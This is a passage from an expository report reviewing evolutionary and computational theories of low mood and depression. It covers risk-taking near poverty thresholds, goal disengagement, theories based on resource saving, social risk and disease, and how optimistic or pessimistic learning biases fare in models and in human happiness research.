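Both extremes were more common among the poorest, as one would expect if some were just above their threshold and others below it, though the increase in risk-takers could be due to chance when poverty was measured by income. The evidence for a switch between avoiding and taking risks is weaker. Du Buisson de Courson found that risk-taking fell and then rose as resources increased, but only when resources were measured by people's own sense of security and the data were fitted with two straight lines joined at a turning point. The pattern didn't reliably appear with a smooth curve or with the measure based on income. The turning point was also so low that only 3.9%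 of answers fell below it.

The measure of security was people's own estimate of how likely they were to become destitute or lose their home or job. It therefore reflects their prospects as well as their reserves, and probably their mood too. Du Buisson de Courson acknowledges that someone in a panic for an unrelated reason might both rate her finances as worse and take more risks. This matters especially for Nettle's theory, because he expects mood to follow how people judge their situation. But neither this analysis nor the games compared the moods of people above and below the threshold. Laboratory studies of how mood affects risky choices address the link between mood and risk-taking more directly.

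Studies of people in severe poverty also show both risk-taking and caution. Du Buisson de Courson cites a study of four groups of herders who could keep drought-resistant camels or smaller animals that were more productive but riskier. In three groups, the poorest households kept mostly the riskier animals. *Living on the edge* combined a survey of 300 British people with interviews of 14 people on very low incomes in France. Most of those just above the threshold were cautious, and many also relied on other people or institutions when money ran short. Such help acts as an extra reserve, so two people with the same income and savings may be on opposite sides of the threshold.

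## Is low mood a way of giving up goals that cannot be reached?

The models so far mostly describe animals looking for food, but people also fail at goals that take years, such as publishing a novel or saving a marriage. In 1975 the psychologist Eric Klinger proposed that low mood helps people give up such goals.

Klinger described a cycle that begins when a person commits herself to a goal. While she makes quick progress, her mood is high and she is willing to take risks. When something blocks her, she first tries harder, and if that doesn't work, her mood falls. According to Nesse's *Explaining depression*, low mood should then make her hold back, save her resources and reconsider her options. If she finds no other way to reach the goal, she loses motivation and can put her effort into something else. If she can't let the goal go, ordinary low mood may turn into severe depression.

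The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed that mood depends on how fast a person is approaching her goal. Suppose a runner wants to cut 10 minutes off her marathon time in 10 weeks, and has cut 2 minutes after four. She is faster than ever, but she is improving by half a minute a week instead of the minute she expected, so the theory predicts that her mood will be low. Turner (2024), in *Bad Feelings, Best Explanations*, cites work by Carver, Scheier and a colleague in which mild low mood depended more on the rate of progress than on any single failure. Carver also found that obstacles to getting something good lower mood more readily than being unable to escape danger does. This fits Nettle and Bateson's proposal that a lack of reward leads to depressed mood and threats lead to anxious mood.

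Nesse's *Is depression an adaptation?* (2000) argues that low mood might help when pursuing a major goal will probably lead to danger, loss, injury or wasted effort. Pessimism and lack of motivation may then be useful because they stop people from acting, for instance from challenging a rival they can't beat. More generally, Nesse claims that mood regulates how much people invest according to how much they gain from it. He compares this with bumblebees, which stop foraging in the evening once the air is so cool that they use more energy than they collect.

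### One goal or everything

The bumblebee has run out of worthwhile things to do, whereas the person in Klinger's cycle is failing to reach one goal. A made-up example shows why the difference matters. Suppose an hour of any activity takes a woman 6 units of effort, and she can write her novel, see friends or work in her garden. The table shows what she expects to gain from an hour of each.

| | Novel | Friends | Garden | Best choice |
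|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before publishers reject the novel** | 10 | 8 | 7 | Write |
| **She lowers her estimate for the novel only** | 4 | 8 | 7 | See friends |
| **She halves her estimate for everything** | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | Rest |

Suppose a writer is working on a novel she can't finish. If she lowers her estimate of the novel's prospects alone, she will switch to a better project. But if low mood halves her estimates for every project, the novel still ranks first, so the mood can't redirect her effort and can only make her stop.

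Nesse supports his theory with Charnov's marginal value theorem, but under that theorem a forager should leave a bush that is running out of fruit sooner when its surroundings are rich. If low mood is a low estimate of the surroundings as a whole, it should make people *slower* to leave a goal that is going badly for another one. It should make them quicker to give up only if the alternative is to do nothing. The idea that low mood moves people on to better goals therefore predicts different behaviour from the idea that it saves effort in bad conditions.

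Failing at one goal justifies a lower estimate of success at others if the cause of the failure affects them too. Turner borrows Nesse's example of early humans hunting mastodons. A hunter who is ill or has quarrelled with his companions has worse prospects at almost everything he might try. Failure can also make other goals harder to reach, as when someone who loses her job loses money and contacts she needs for them.

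If mood works as an estimate of how favourable the environment is, it should fall much further after four failures at different things than after four at the same thing. Suppose a person has a 20% chance of being in bad circumstances, and that any project fails 60% of the time in bad circumstances and 30% of the time in good ones. After one project fails, the probability of bad circumstances rises to 33%, but the chance that the next project will fail rises only from 36% to 40%. After four different projects fail, the probability of bad circumstances is 80% and the chance that the next project will fail is 54%. But if one novel is rejected four times because it is bad, the rejections count as roughly one failure.

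### Do people in a low mood give up more easily?

Wrosch and Miller (2009), in *Depressive Symptoms Can Be Useful*, followed 97 girls in Vancouver, aged 15 to 19 at the start, for 19 months. Almost all were at high risk of depression, because a close relative had had it or because of how they tended to think, but none had ever had a psychiatric disorder. They filled in a depression questionnaire four times. Three times during the first 13 months, they also reported how they usually react when they have to stop pursuing an important goal.

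Girls who started with more depressive symptoms became better at letting go of goals over the 13 months. On a scale from 4 to 20, those with the most symptoms gained about 2 points, while those with the fewest hardly changed. Symptoms at the start explained 21% of the variation in this change. They didn't predict changes in the ability to take up new goals.

Girls who became better at letting go of goals became less depressed afterwards. After adjusting for earlier symptoms, Wrosch and Miller found that this improvement explained a further 3% of the differences in symptoms at the end, with a standardised effect of −0.19. This result is fragile, because without that adjustment, girls who found it easier to let go at 13 months were no less depressed at 19 months (the correlation was −0.02). The girls were also describing their general habits, so the questionnaires didn't establish whether any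 of them had a goal she couldn't reach, or whether she gave it up.

Koppe and Rothermund (2017), in *Let it go*, gave anagrams to people with and without depression. Some of the anagrams had no solution, so it was best to abandon them quickly. PsyBlog's *This Positive View Of Depression Says It Is Sometimes A ‘Useful State’* reports that the depressed people spent less time than the others on the unsolvable anagrams and the same amount of time on the solvable ones.

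Depressed people may give up sooner on every task, rather than being better at recognising a hopeless one. Someone who gives up after two minutes and someone who gives up after four will both finish an anagram that takes one minute, and they will differ only on the impossible ones. Rothermund's own view is closer to the first explanation. In a press release from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, he attributes the result to the general lack of motivation typical of many patients with depression. A study could distinguish the two explanations by including a few solvable anagrams that take longer than most depressed people are willing to persist.

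Other studies suggest that people with depression give up goals more readily but don't easily take up new ones. *Goal Fluency, Pessimism and Disengagement in Depression* compared 42 depressed adults with 51 others. The depressed adults said they found it easier to give up unattainable goals and harder to take up new ones, and they listed fewer things they wanted to achieve. Haase (2021) found that well-being predicted improvements in people's ability to take up new goals, while depressive symptoms did not. We would expect this pattern if low mood lowered the estimate for everything. It fits less well with the last stage of Klinger's cycle, in which the person moves on.

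One experiment provides some evidence against this idea. In *The perils of aiming too high* (2018), 50 people without a diagnosis set themselves goals before a mental task. When the task was hard, people with many depressive symptoms tended to set goals they couldn't reach, whereas those with few symptoms adjusted theirs. The sample was small, and setting a goal isn't the same as persisting with one, but if low mood reflects a low estimate of one's chances, people with many symptoms should have set easier goals.

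### Saving effort, avoiding rejection or fighting infection?

Turner defends a version of Nesse's view that he calls the propitiousness theory. According to this theory, low mood evolved to limit people's use of resources, such as energy, food or the goodwill of friends, when they are less likely than usual to gain more than they put in. Propitiousness is therefore very close to what this account has called favourability.

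According to Turner, a theory of low mood must explain what reliably triggers it and how it reliably changes behaviour, and must show that these changes helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. He argues that the triggers and the effects are both very general. People's mood falls after they lose a job, a partner or their health, and also after failures that nobody else knows about. Whatever the cause, depressed people socialise less, work less, spend less time on their children and wash less. Some of these activities recover when treatment relieves the depression, which suggests that the depression was reducing them.

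Turner relies on Nesse's model of three investment strategies to show that the response would have been useful. One investor always stakes the same amount, another always stakes 10% of what it has, and a "moody" one stakes more after successes and less after failures. The moody investor does best if successes and failures tend to come in runs.

A simpler case shows the reason. Suppose each venture wins or loses the amount staked, and each result has a 70% chance of matching the last. Someone who always stakes 1 gains 0.4 on average after a success and loses 0.4 after a failure, so he breaks even. Someone who stakes 1.5 after a success and 0.5 after a failure gains 0.6 and loses 0.2, an average profit of 0.2 per venture. If the last result had no effect on the odds of the next, he would make nothing on average. The calculation justifies caution after failure within one series of ventures.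 It justifies caution about everything only if failure in one series also makes failure more likely in all the others. Turner's argument depends on that assumption, which Nesse's model doesn't establish.

The main rival is the social risk theory of Nicholas Allen and Paul Badcock. They argue that low mood protects people whose group may be about to reject them because they have become more of a burden than a help. Such a person should watch for signs of disapproval, behave submissively and avoid competing with others. The theory explains some features of low mood that saving energy doesn't, such as low self-esteem and sensitivity to slights. It also fits evidence, cited by Nesse, that depression tends to follow events that trap or humiliate people more than it follows stress in general. In a mathematical model, withdrawing from others can reduce the social risk.

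Turner objects that failing at a painting in private lowers mood without endangering the painter's place in the group. An advocate of the social theory could reply that the painter learns from the failure about skills that other people will eventually judge. Turner's stronger point is that a depressed person's poor hygiene makes others *more* likely to reject them.

According to the disease theory, low mood helps people avoid infection, avoid spreading it and recover from it. The best evidence for this theory is that inflammation and depression often occur together, and that treatment with interferon, a substance the body uses to fight infection, can cause depression. Fatigue and withdrawal are sensible responses to infection because they save energy for the immune system and keep the patient away from other people.

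Turner again points to hygiene, since people in low mood wash less and someone trying to avoid infection should wash more. He adds that disgust already protects people from disease, so a second system for the same purpose would bring no benefit. Neither argument does much to weaken the part of the theory about recovery. Disgust keeps people away from germs but doesn't help them get better. Turner himself explains poor hygiene by saying that washing takes energy, which would also explain why someone saving energy to fight an infection washes less. His case against both rival theories also relies heavily on hygiene, and the research he cites on it is a study of handwashing in children and people's own reports that low mood puts them off washing.

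In two further theories, depression is a way of solving problems. Paul Andrews and Anderson Thomson propose that it helps people analyse complex problems. Loss of interest in other things would then help by removing distractions. This may explain why depressed people think so persistently about what has gone wrong, but the theory needs evidence that this thinking produces solutions. Edward Hagen sees depression as a form of bargaining. A new mother who can't cope alone may get more help if she stops functioning, much as workers may get better pay by going on strike. Critics ask why ordinary sadness wouldn't be enough to bring help. Hagen can reply that a mother loses little by showing sadness, so relatives whose interests conflict with hers may ignore it. The bargaining theory makes the distinctive prediction that depression should lift when other people give way, even if the sufferer's own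 efforts are no more successful than before.

These theories are more compatible than Turner suggests by setting them against each other. Illness and rejection both make effort less rewarding, so a general estimate of how favourable the environment is would respond to both. The rival theories add to this explanation only where they predict a response that saving effort doesn't explain.

### One low mood or several?

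Turner assumes that a single system produces every kind of low mood. Keller and Nesse (2005), in *Is low mood an adaptation?*, looked for differences between kinds of low mood. They asked 337 American students to describe the week in the past year when they had felt worst, explain why they had felt that way and report their symptoms. Three people who hadn't seen the symptoms sorted the explanations into categories. Keller and Nesse had predicted which symptoms would be most useful in each situation.

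| Cause | Symptoms they predicted | Did the pattern appear? |
|---|---|---|
| **Death of a loved one** | Sadness, crying | Yes |
| **End of a romance** | Sadness, crying | Yes |
| **Social isolation** | Sadness, crying, self-reproach | Yes |
| **Failure at an important goal** | Fatigue, pessimism, self-reproach, sadness | Largely |
| **Stress** | Fatigue, pessimism, disturbed sleep | No |
| **Winter** | Fatigue, pessimism, more eating and sleeping | Yes |

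The reasoning is that crying brings comfort and may strengthen relationships after a loss, while fatigue and pessimism prevent wasted effort after a failure. The kind of setback explained only about 6.6% of the variation in the pattern of symptoms (partial eta squared 0.066), so people with the same kind of setback still differed a great deal. The students were also recalling events from up to a year earlier, and Keller and Nesse note that people may find it easier to admit to crying over a death than over a rejection from business school. Nesse reports that a larger study again linked fatigue to failure and stress, and sadness to bereavement and break-ups.

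Turner accepts that symptoms vary with the cause, but replies that nobody has shown low mood producing different *behaviour* that solves a different problem in each case. Crying is behaviour, though, and Keller and Nesse offer a reason why it should help more after a bereavement than after a failed exam. They have not shown that crying helped the students, so Turner's objection still has some force.

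Turner's positive arguments for a single system are weaker. He notes that antidepressants improve low mood whatever caused it. But Nesse observes that they also relieve anxiety, which Turner attributes to a different system, so one drug can evidently affect more than one system. Turner also says that people in a hypomanic state, a milder form of mania, can't feel low about anything. This is better evidence for something shared, but it is compatible with a common core that different situations modify, which is what Keller and Nesse conclude. They compare low mood with the immune system, which has both general reactions and reactions to particular kinds of invader.

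If they are right, a favourability estimate could be common to all low moods, but it wouldn't explain everything about them. It best explains the fatigue and pessimism that follow failure, and it explains rather poorly why a bereaved person cries.

### When low mood does harm

Severe depression seems a poor way to save resources, because it damages people's health, work and relationships and can end in suicide. The usual reply is that a useful system can malfunction, as the capacity for pain does in chronic pain. Nettle (2003) classes Nesse's theory as a "dysregulation" model for this reason. The theory explains why people are capable of low mood without implying that depression is, or ever was, an advantage.

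Turner goes further, arguing that most depression comes from a system that is working properly. He points out that a severe setback comes before more than 80% of episodes and that depression is most common in early adulthood, whereas most diseases become more common with age. He also takes its reliable causes and effects as a sign that it is an adaptation. These aren't enough to show that it is one, because sunburn has them too and is not an adaptation. Nesse, by contrast, says plainly that serious depression is not an adaptation.

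They are closer than this suggests, because a system can work properly and still do harm in a particular case. Nesse distinguishes four cases: a normal system produces low mood that helps, a normal system produces low mood that is useless or harmful this time, the system is too sensitive, or the system is so faulty that depression arises without any cause. The second case is like a smoke detector going off over burnt toast, and the last is like one going off when nothing is burning.

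Depression also often continues after conditions improve. Turner cites evidence that good events, such as a promotion after an earlier failure or a new relationship after a break-up, tend to shorten an episode. The theory allows two explanations for why some people stay depressed anyway. They may be resting and so failing to discover that things have improved, as in the optimal inactivity model, or their mood system may have become faulty. Nesse mentions that each episode seems to make the next one easier to trigger, which could reflect either damage or an adjustment to a harsh environment. A series of successes should eventually restore a person's mood if she only lacks evidence that things have improved, but may make little difference if the system is faulty.

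The third objection is to the central idea of Klinger's theory. Depressed people often ruminate, or think over and over about what has gone wrong, and this may keep them attached to the goal they ought to give up. A woman who has stopped writing but lies awake over her rejected novel hasn't fully disengaged. She has withdrawn her effort but not her commitment, so she still suffers from her lack of progress.

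Nesse, following Klinger, would say that her depression is severe *because* she can't let go. Research that Nesse cites gives this some support. People became more distressed as it grew clear that they would not achieve a goal such as having children, and much less distressed once they gave it up. But if the system is working when low mood leads people to give up a goal and failing when it leads them to cling to one, no observation of a depressed person's goals can count against the theory. Turner's answer to Nettle's point about starving animals raises the same problem. When severe hunger makes an animal restless and reckless, Turner says that hunger has overridden its low mood, so both inactivity and frantic activity fit the theory.

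It is legitimate to explain an outcome that doesn't fit the theory as a malfunction if there is evidence of the malfunction besides that outcome. Turner, for example, counts depression without any trigger as a fault. A researcher could test the theory by recording people's goals before a setback and predicting that those whose mood falls furthest will abandon unreachable goals soonest and feel better afterwards. If they abandoned reachable goals just as fast, or kept pursuing unreachable ones, that would count against the theory unless separate evidence showed that most of them had a faulty system.

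Nesse suggests a more direct test. If a drug reliably blocked low mood, people who took it should persist too long with hopeless projects. The nearest evidence comes from rodents placed in a tank of water with no way out. Animals on antidepressants swim longer before they stop and float, and Nesse argues that in nature they would drown sooner, because floating saves energy. The theory predicts this longer swimming, but a drug that simply made animals more active would produce it too.

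## Can an optimistic or pessimistic estimate do better than an accurate one?

This report has so far treated a mistaken estimate of the surroundings as harmful, even when bad luck made the mistake unavoidable. Some biologists and psychologists argue that mistakes in one direction can be an advantage, and that natural selection has led animals and people to expect better or worse than the evidence warrants. To judge that claim, we need to ask whether "optimistic" describes what an animal believes or only what it does.

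### Biased behaviour and biased belief

Suppose an attempt has a 0.4 chance of gaining 3 and a 0.6 chance of losing 1. Its average value is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so an agent that knows the exact odds should make the attempt, although it will probably fail. The attempt is worth making whenever the chance of success is above 0.25. The agent's belief is accurate, even though someone who watched it fail repeatedly might call it an optimist. Houston, Trimmer and colleagues reviewed how biologists apply the words "optimism" and "pessimism" to animals in *Is optimism optimal?*, and found the terms often poorly defined and likely to cause confusion.

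Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, distinguish outcome biases, which lie in what an animal does, from cognitive biases, which lie in what it believes. They say that outcome biases are suboptimal but cognitive biases can be optimal. A false belief can help by making up for some other fault. For example, an agent might act only when success seems likelier than failure, when it would do best to act whenever the chance of success is above 0.25. If it adds 0.25 to every probability, it will act at the right times.

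An agent with accurate beliefs that weighs gains against losses would do just as well, so unequal payoffs alone never give the false belief an advantage. They can also make the false belief harmful. If another attempt gains 1 or loses 3, it is worth making only when the chance of success is above 0.75. The agent that adds 0.25 to the true chance will still try when that chance is 0.5, and will lose 1 unit per attempt on average.

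Many decisions with different payoffs depend on the same estimate of favourability, so an estimate inflated to suit one decision will be wrong for others. Nettle and Bateson's formula avoids this problem by keeping the probability of a predator accurate and changing the threshold for responding according to how harmful it is to miss a predator or to react when there is none.

### Error management

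Martie Haselton and David Buss introduced error management theory in 2000, and Haselton later developed it with Daniel Nettle. It starts from the same premise as the smoke detector principle, that one kind of error can do more harm than another, but extends it to belief. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) summarise the theory as the claim that cognitive biases may be design features instead of flaws. Johnson, Blumstein, Fowler and Haselton (2013) see growing evidence that such biases solved decision problems in our evolutionary past.

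A walker who jumps back from a curved stick may believe it is a snake, or she may think it is probably a stick but jump anyway because a bite would be much worse than a wasted jump. Her jump looks the same in both cases. A bet at even stakes would help distinguish the two, since someone who thought it was probably a stick would bet on the stick. Marshall and colleagues point out that evidence about cognitive biases is hard to collect because the biases are part of the individual's own experience.

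Error management explains a false belief only if something stops the brain from holding an accurate belief and separately weighing the harm each kind of error would do. Such an obstacle is plausible when there may be a snake underfoot, because there is no time to weigh anything, but it is less obvious for a mood, which can take days to form.

### When conditions vary

*Environmental variability can select for optimism or pessimism*, a 2011 paper by John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and colleagues, argues that the way surroundings vary can favour either bias. In a hypothetical example, an animal can breed boldly or cautiously without knowing whether conditions are good.

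| | Offspring in good conditions | Offspring in bad conditions | Average | Growth per year if good and bad years are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bold** | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.41 |
| **Cautious** | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.73 |

If whole years are good or bad for everyone, a line's growth over several years is the product of its yearly offspring numbers. Over one good year and one bad year, one bold animal becomes 2 and one cautious animal becomes 3, so the cautious line grows faster even though its average number of offspring per year is lower. An observer who thought that animals maximise their average number of offspring would infer that the cautious animals put the chance of a good year below a third, when it is really a half. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* makes the general point by comparing three strategies with the same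 average fertility. The least variable has the highest fitness, so organisms in fluctuating surroundings should act as pessimists.

Now suppose that some places are good and others bad, that they stay that way for generations, and that animals stay where they were born. Even if only one place in ten is good, a bold founder has about 102 descendants on average after five generations, compared with 10 for a cautious one, because the bold line multiplies so fast in the good places. Until those places fill up, natural selection favours animals that act as though good places were common.

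Neither case requires a false belief. An animal that knew the true odds and chose what made its lineage grow fastest would be cautious in the first case and bold in the second. It would do even better if it could find out what kind of year or place it was in.

*It is optimal to be optimistic about survival* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2012) found that an organism that can't reliably estimate its risk of dying should act as if the risk were below the average for its species. Suppose the daily risk is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. The animal can expect to live 50 days at the lower risk and about 6 at the higher. These average 28 days, which is the life expectancy at a risk of 3.6%, whereas at the average risk of 10% it would be only 10 days. The animal should therefore save more for the future than the average risk suggests. Surviving also gives it evidence that the risk is low. After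 ten days, the chance that its surroundings are the safer ones rises from 50% to 86%.

*Trust your gut* describes a pessimistic bias that does make up for a limitation. The study simulated small birds over 2,000 hours of winter, with a food supply that switched between good and bad. One type of bird couldn't track the changes and had to behave as though the chance of good conditions were fixed. The best fixed value was always below the true one, because eating too much in good conditions does less harm than eating too little in bad ones. Birds that judged conditions by their fat did much better than these birds when good and bad periods were long and about equally common. A Bayesian learner also usually did better, although the fixed bias can win if learning is enough of a burden.

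These pessimistic birds forage harder and so meet more predators. Low mood should make them rest instead, so the advantage of pessimism about food is not evidence that low mood is useful.

### Contests

In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler (2009) modelled two individuals who can each claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, it gets the prize without losing anything. If both do, each loses c and the stronger gets the prize. Each individual knows its own strength but overestimates or underestimates its rival's by a fixed amount, and it claims the prize if it thinks it is the stronger. Johnson and Fowler then added a bias to each individual's opinion of its own strength and let that bias evolve.

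| Prize divided by cost of fighting (r/c) | What can evolve |
|---|---|
| **Above 3/2** | Overconfidence as large as the error about rivals |
| **Between 1/3 and 3/2** | A mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals, or accurate ones if the error is small |
| **Below 1/3** | Underconfidence, or with moderate uncertainty a mixture of accurate and very underconfident individuals |

When the errors followed a bell curve, overconfidence evolved above a ratio of about 0.7 and underconfidence below it. Accurate self-assessment was stable only exactly at that threshold. The bias grew as individuals became less certain about their rivals. Overconfidence helps because a stronger but cautious rival sometimes leaves the prize unclaimed.

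The individuals in this model are limited by a rule that compares strengths and ignores what the prize is worth. Consider an agent that has only a 30% chance of beating a rival that fights, when the rival has an even chance of claiming the prize. If the prize is worth 2 and a fight costs 1, claiming is worth

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 2 − 1) = 0.8.

Claiming a prize worth only 0.2 loses 0.37, so an agent that knew it was probably weaker should claim the first prize but not this one. Johnson and Fowler accept that overconfidence is a shortcut to the results of a more demanding calculation. A fully Bayesian agent could make that calculation and do at least as well against the same rivals. Marshall and colleagues find some explanations still lacking in crucial respects, including overestimating one's chances in conflicts.

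Sincere overconfidence might also help if it frightened rivals more than a deliberate bluff would. Johnson and Fowler leave this out, since nobody in their model can see how confident anyone else is.

Overconfidence leads to more fights, and in the model fights become more common as prizes become more valuable. A bias that evolved when fighting did little harm can persist after fighting becomes more harmful. Johnson and Fowler expect people to be most overconfident when uncertainty is greatest, as in international relations or new technology, where mistakes can be disastrous.

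### Optimism that makes a learner explore

Three bushes yield 4, 0 and 5 berries a visit, an average of 3. A simple learner always visits the bush with the highest estimate, then corrects that estimate by half the prediction error. If it starts with the accurate average of 3 for every bush and happens to try the 4-berry bush first, its estimate for that bush rises to 3.5 and it never visits the others. If it starts with an estimate of 10 for every bush, each bush yields less than it expects, so it lowers its estimates and keeps switching. It visits the 4-berry bush three times and the empty one once before it settles on the 5-berry bush.

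After two visits the optimist has 4 berries and the accurate learner has 8. After eight visits they both have 32, and from then on the optimist gains one more berry per visit than the accurate learner. False optimism can therefore benefit a forager that has enough time left to use what it finds.

*The Glass is Half-Full* found much the same in simulated animals that were new to an area. They left a patch when they expected to do better elsewhere, so the optimists left sooner and saw more patches. *The Glass is Half-Full* compares animals with different abilities:

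| | Best starting estimate |
|---|---|
| **Learns the average quality of patches but can't return to good ones** | The true average |
| **Remembers good patches but never changes its estimate** | About 20% too high, if it forages for long enough |
| **Does both** | Too high by any amount, if it forages for long enough |

Memory makes optimism useful because an animal that has seen many patches can keep returning to the best of them. When there was little time to forage, even animals with memory did best when their starting estimate was the true average. An extreme optimist that couldn't change its estimate never stopped exploring, because no set of patches was as good as it expected.

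Designers of machine learning systems often use optimistic starting values for the same purpose. *The pursuit of happiness* describes a related method, in which the agent subtracts an aspiration level from every reward, so that familiar options look disappointing and untried ones look better. These agents learned faster but were less happy, if happiness is defined as the reward left after such adjustments. They performed worse when the aspiration level was too high, and when the options were very similar they stayed dissatisfied without performing any better.

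A fully Bayesian forager wouldn't need a biased estimate, because it could include what it would learn from a visit in the visit's value. The agent that chooses between trying and resting does the same.

Pessimism has the opposite drawback, because it stops an animal from collecting the evidence that would correct it. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* describes simulated foxes that dig up burrows and sometimes find badgers. Almost all the foxes in bad surroundings realised this, but a substantial minority in good surroundings met several badgers early on, wrongly concluded that the surroundings were bad, and stopped digging. Like the agents that rested through good conditions, these foxes were following the best possible rule.

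### Learning more from good news or from bad

A learner can also become biased by correcting its estimate by different fractions after good and bad surprises. Let a⁺ be its learning rate when a result is better than expected and a⁻ its rate when a result is worse. If an option pays 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing, the estimate settles around the value at which the two kinds of correction balance:

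V = a⁺p / [a⁺p + a⁻(1 − p)].

With equal rates, V = p. If one rate is four times the other, a learner choosing between two options ends up with these estimates.

| Chances of reward | Learns more from good news | Learns more from bad news |
|---|---|---|
| **10% and 20%** | 0.31 and 0.50 | 0.03 and 0.06 |
| **80% and 90%** | 0.94 and 0.97 | 0.50 and 0.69 |

The true difference is 0.10 in both rows. Where rewards are rare, the optimistic learner estimates it as 0.19 and the pessimistic one as 0.03. Where rewards are common, these results swap. Overestimating the difference helps an agent that chooses partly at random and picks the better option more reliably when its estimates are further apart. Such an agent therefore benefits from optimism where rewards are rare and from pessimism where they are common. Caze and Van Der Meer (2010), in *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates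 for positive and negative outcomes*, linked this kind of learning to people's optimism and to differences in their usual level of happiness.

A Bayesian agent that always chose the better option on the evidence would gain nothing from exaggerating the difference between the options. The distortion also makes the estimate unreliable for other purposes. The optimistic learner in the first row ranks the gambles correctly but greatly overestimates how favourable its surroundings are. If resting brought a guaranteed 0.25, it would gamble instead, because it values the better gamble at 0.50 when it is worth only 0.20.

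*An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* raises a similar problem. The agent in the model believes that its environment offers good outcomes, and it carries that belief from one task to another. That belief would not help someone fishing in a river where pollution has killed all the fish.

Whether a biased estimate helps depends on how volatile the environment is, as well as how rich. In simulations described in *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, agents in stable surroundings tended to earn more when they learned slowly from bad news. In volatile surroundings they earned more when they learned quickly from both good and bad news, especially bad. Most bad surprises in stable surroundings are just bad luck, but when the best option changes, an agent that keeps choosing the old one gets a run of bad surprises and has to learn from them to switch.

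Germain Lefebvre and colleagues showed in 2022 that a related bias can increase rewards. Their simulated agents learned more from good news about the option they had chosen and from bad news about the one they had rejected. This widened the gap between their estimates for better and worse options. The wider gap helped most when choices were noisy, so this bias also makes up for a limitation.

*Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* cites several studies in which humans and some animals gave more weight to good surprises than to bad ones. It also cites evidence that bad experiences produce faster learning and longer memories, so humans may have no single bias. Some artificial learners are also biased. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) fitted learning rates to a language model's choices between slot machines, and found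 0.87 for good news and 0.10 for bad. A learner with rates like these would estimate that a machine that paid half the time paid about 90% of the time.

Such figures are hard to interpret, because someone who tends to repeat her choices will also seem to ignore bad news about them. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (2024) compares the adaptive value of a bias towards good news with that of a tendency to repeat choices. Unequal learning can also be an accurate response to the surroundings. The people Pulcu and Browning tested learned more from whichever kind of outcome was more informative.

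### Pessimistic learning and depression

Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding*, propose that unequal learning rates contribute to depression. They build on a suggestion by Daniel Bennett and Yael Niv that depressed people learn less than normal from good surprises, and as much as normal or more from bad ones. If someone learns four times as fast from losses as from wins, her estimate V of a gamble with even odds of winning or losing $1 settles where 1 − V = 4 × (1 + V), at a loss of 60 cents. She will expect too little wherever results are uncertain, and she will avoid risks, since an even chance of $1 or nothing will seem worth 20 cents rather than 50. Botvinick and colleagues suggest that depressed mood may directly express such low expectations.

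The new part of their theory concerns dopamine neurons, the brain cells that signal prediction errors. Recordings suggest that some respond more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones, so the brain learns a range of estimates from optimistic to pessimistic. Together these represent how widely rewards vary, which a single average can't do. A healthy brain could therefore use biased estimates without being biased overall. In rodents, prolonged mild stress silences many dopamine neurons. Botvinick and colleagues suggest that depression mainly silences the optimistic ones. When they removed these from a simulation, the simulated agent valued its prospects less, learned faster from losses than from gains and avoided gambles.

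The selective loss of optimistic neurons has been described as the most speculative part of the theory. Experiments don't always find that depressed people avoid risk or learn less from good outcomes. The theory also leaves out disturbed sleep, and it doesn't directly explain why depressed people make gloomy predictions about particular events.

Botvinick and colleagues ask whether silencing the optimistic neurons might be an adaptation to the environment. The table of learning rates suggests that it would work poorly where rewards are rare, because a pessimistic learner can hardly tell one option from another there. It would make more sense in a volatile environment, where bad news often means that something has changed, though a well-adapted animal would then learn quickly from good news as well. A first test would be to record from dopamine neurons in stressed rodents. If the theory is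 right, the neurons that respond most to good surprises should be the ones that have fallen silent.

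## Does human mood follow the level of reward, its change, or the success of one's own actions?

Botvinick and colleagues predict that someone who learns mostly from bad outcomes will have a low mood, because she expects so little. But if mood follows surprises, her mood should be fairly good. She values an even chance of $1 or nothing at only 20 cents, so on average the gamble pays 30 cents more than she expects, however often she plays. Someone who learns mostly from good outcomes values the same gamble at 80 cents, so it keeps disappointing him. Eldar and colleagues suggest that learning too little from bad outcomes can cause persistent low mood in this way.

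The two theories therefore trace depression to opposite biases. To choose between them, we need to know whether mood follows the level of reward, changes in it, or something else, such as how well a person's own actions are working.

### A formula for momentary happiness

In 2014 Robb Rutledge and colleagues had people choose between safe amounts of money and gambles, and asked them repeatedly how happy they were. They then fitted an equation to the answers. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* gives it as

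Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j),

where each sum runs over all the choices so far, from j = 1 to t. CR is the certain reward, if the person took the safe option. EV is the expected value, or average payoff, of a gamble she took, and RPE is that gamble's prediction error. The forgetting factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes older events count for less. At γ = 0.7, the previous choice has 70% of the weight of the latest one, and the choice before that has 49%. The constant w₀ is the person's baseline happiness, and the other weights measure how strongly each kind of event affects her.

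According to Eldar and colleagues, the main finding was that happiness depended on whether things were going better than expected, not on how much people had earned in total. Rutledge's group found the same in a smartphone version of the experiment with 18,420 participants. In the laboratory, activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that receives dopamine signals about prediction errors, correlated with the happiness ratings that followed.

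Some algebra shows how much of this depends on surprise. Because the prediction error is the result minus the expected value, each gamble contributes

w₃ × result − (w₃ − w₂) × expected value.

If w₂ and w₃ are equal, the expected value cancels out and happiness is a fading sum of winnings. A high expectation makes a given result less pleasing only if w₃ is larger than w₂. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, found that w₃ was larger in all four groups they tested with a similar game, so surprise seems to matter there. However, *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* predicted happiness without surprise, using only a fading sum of rewards, although it explained only about a quarter of the variation.

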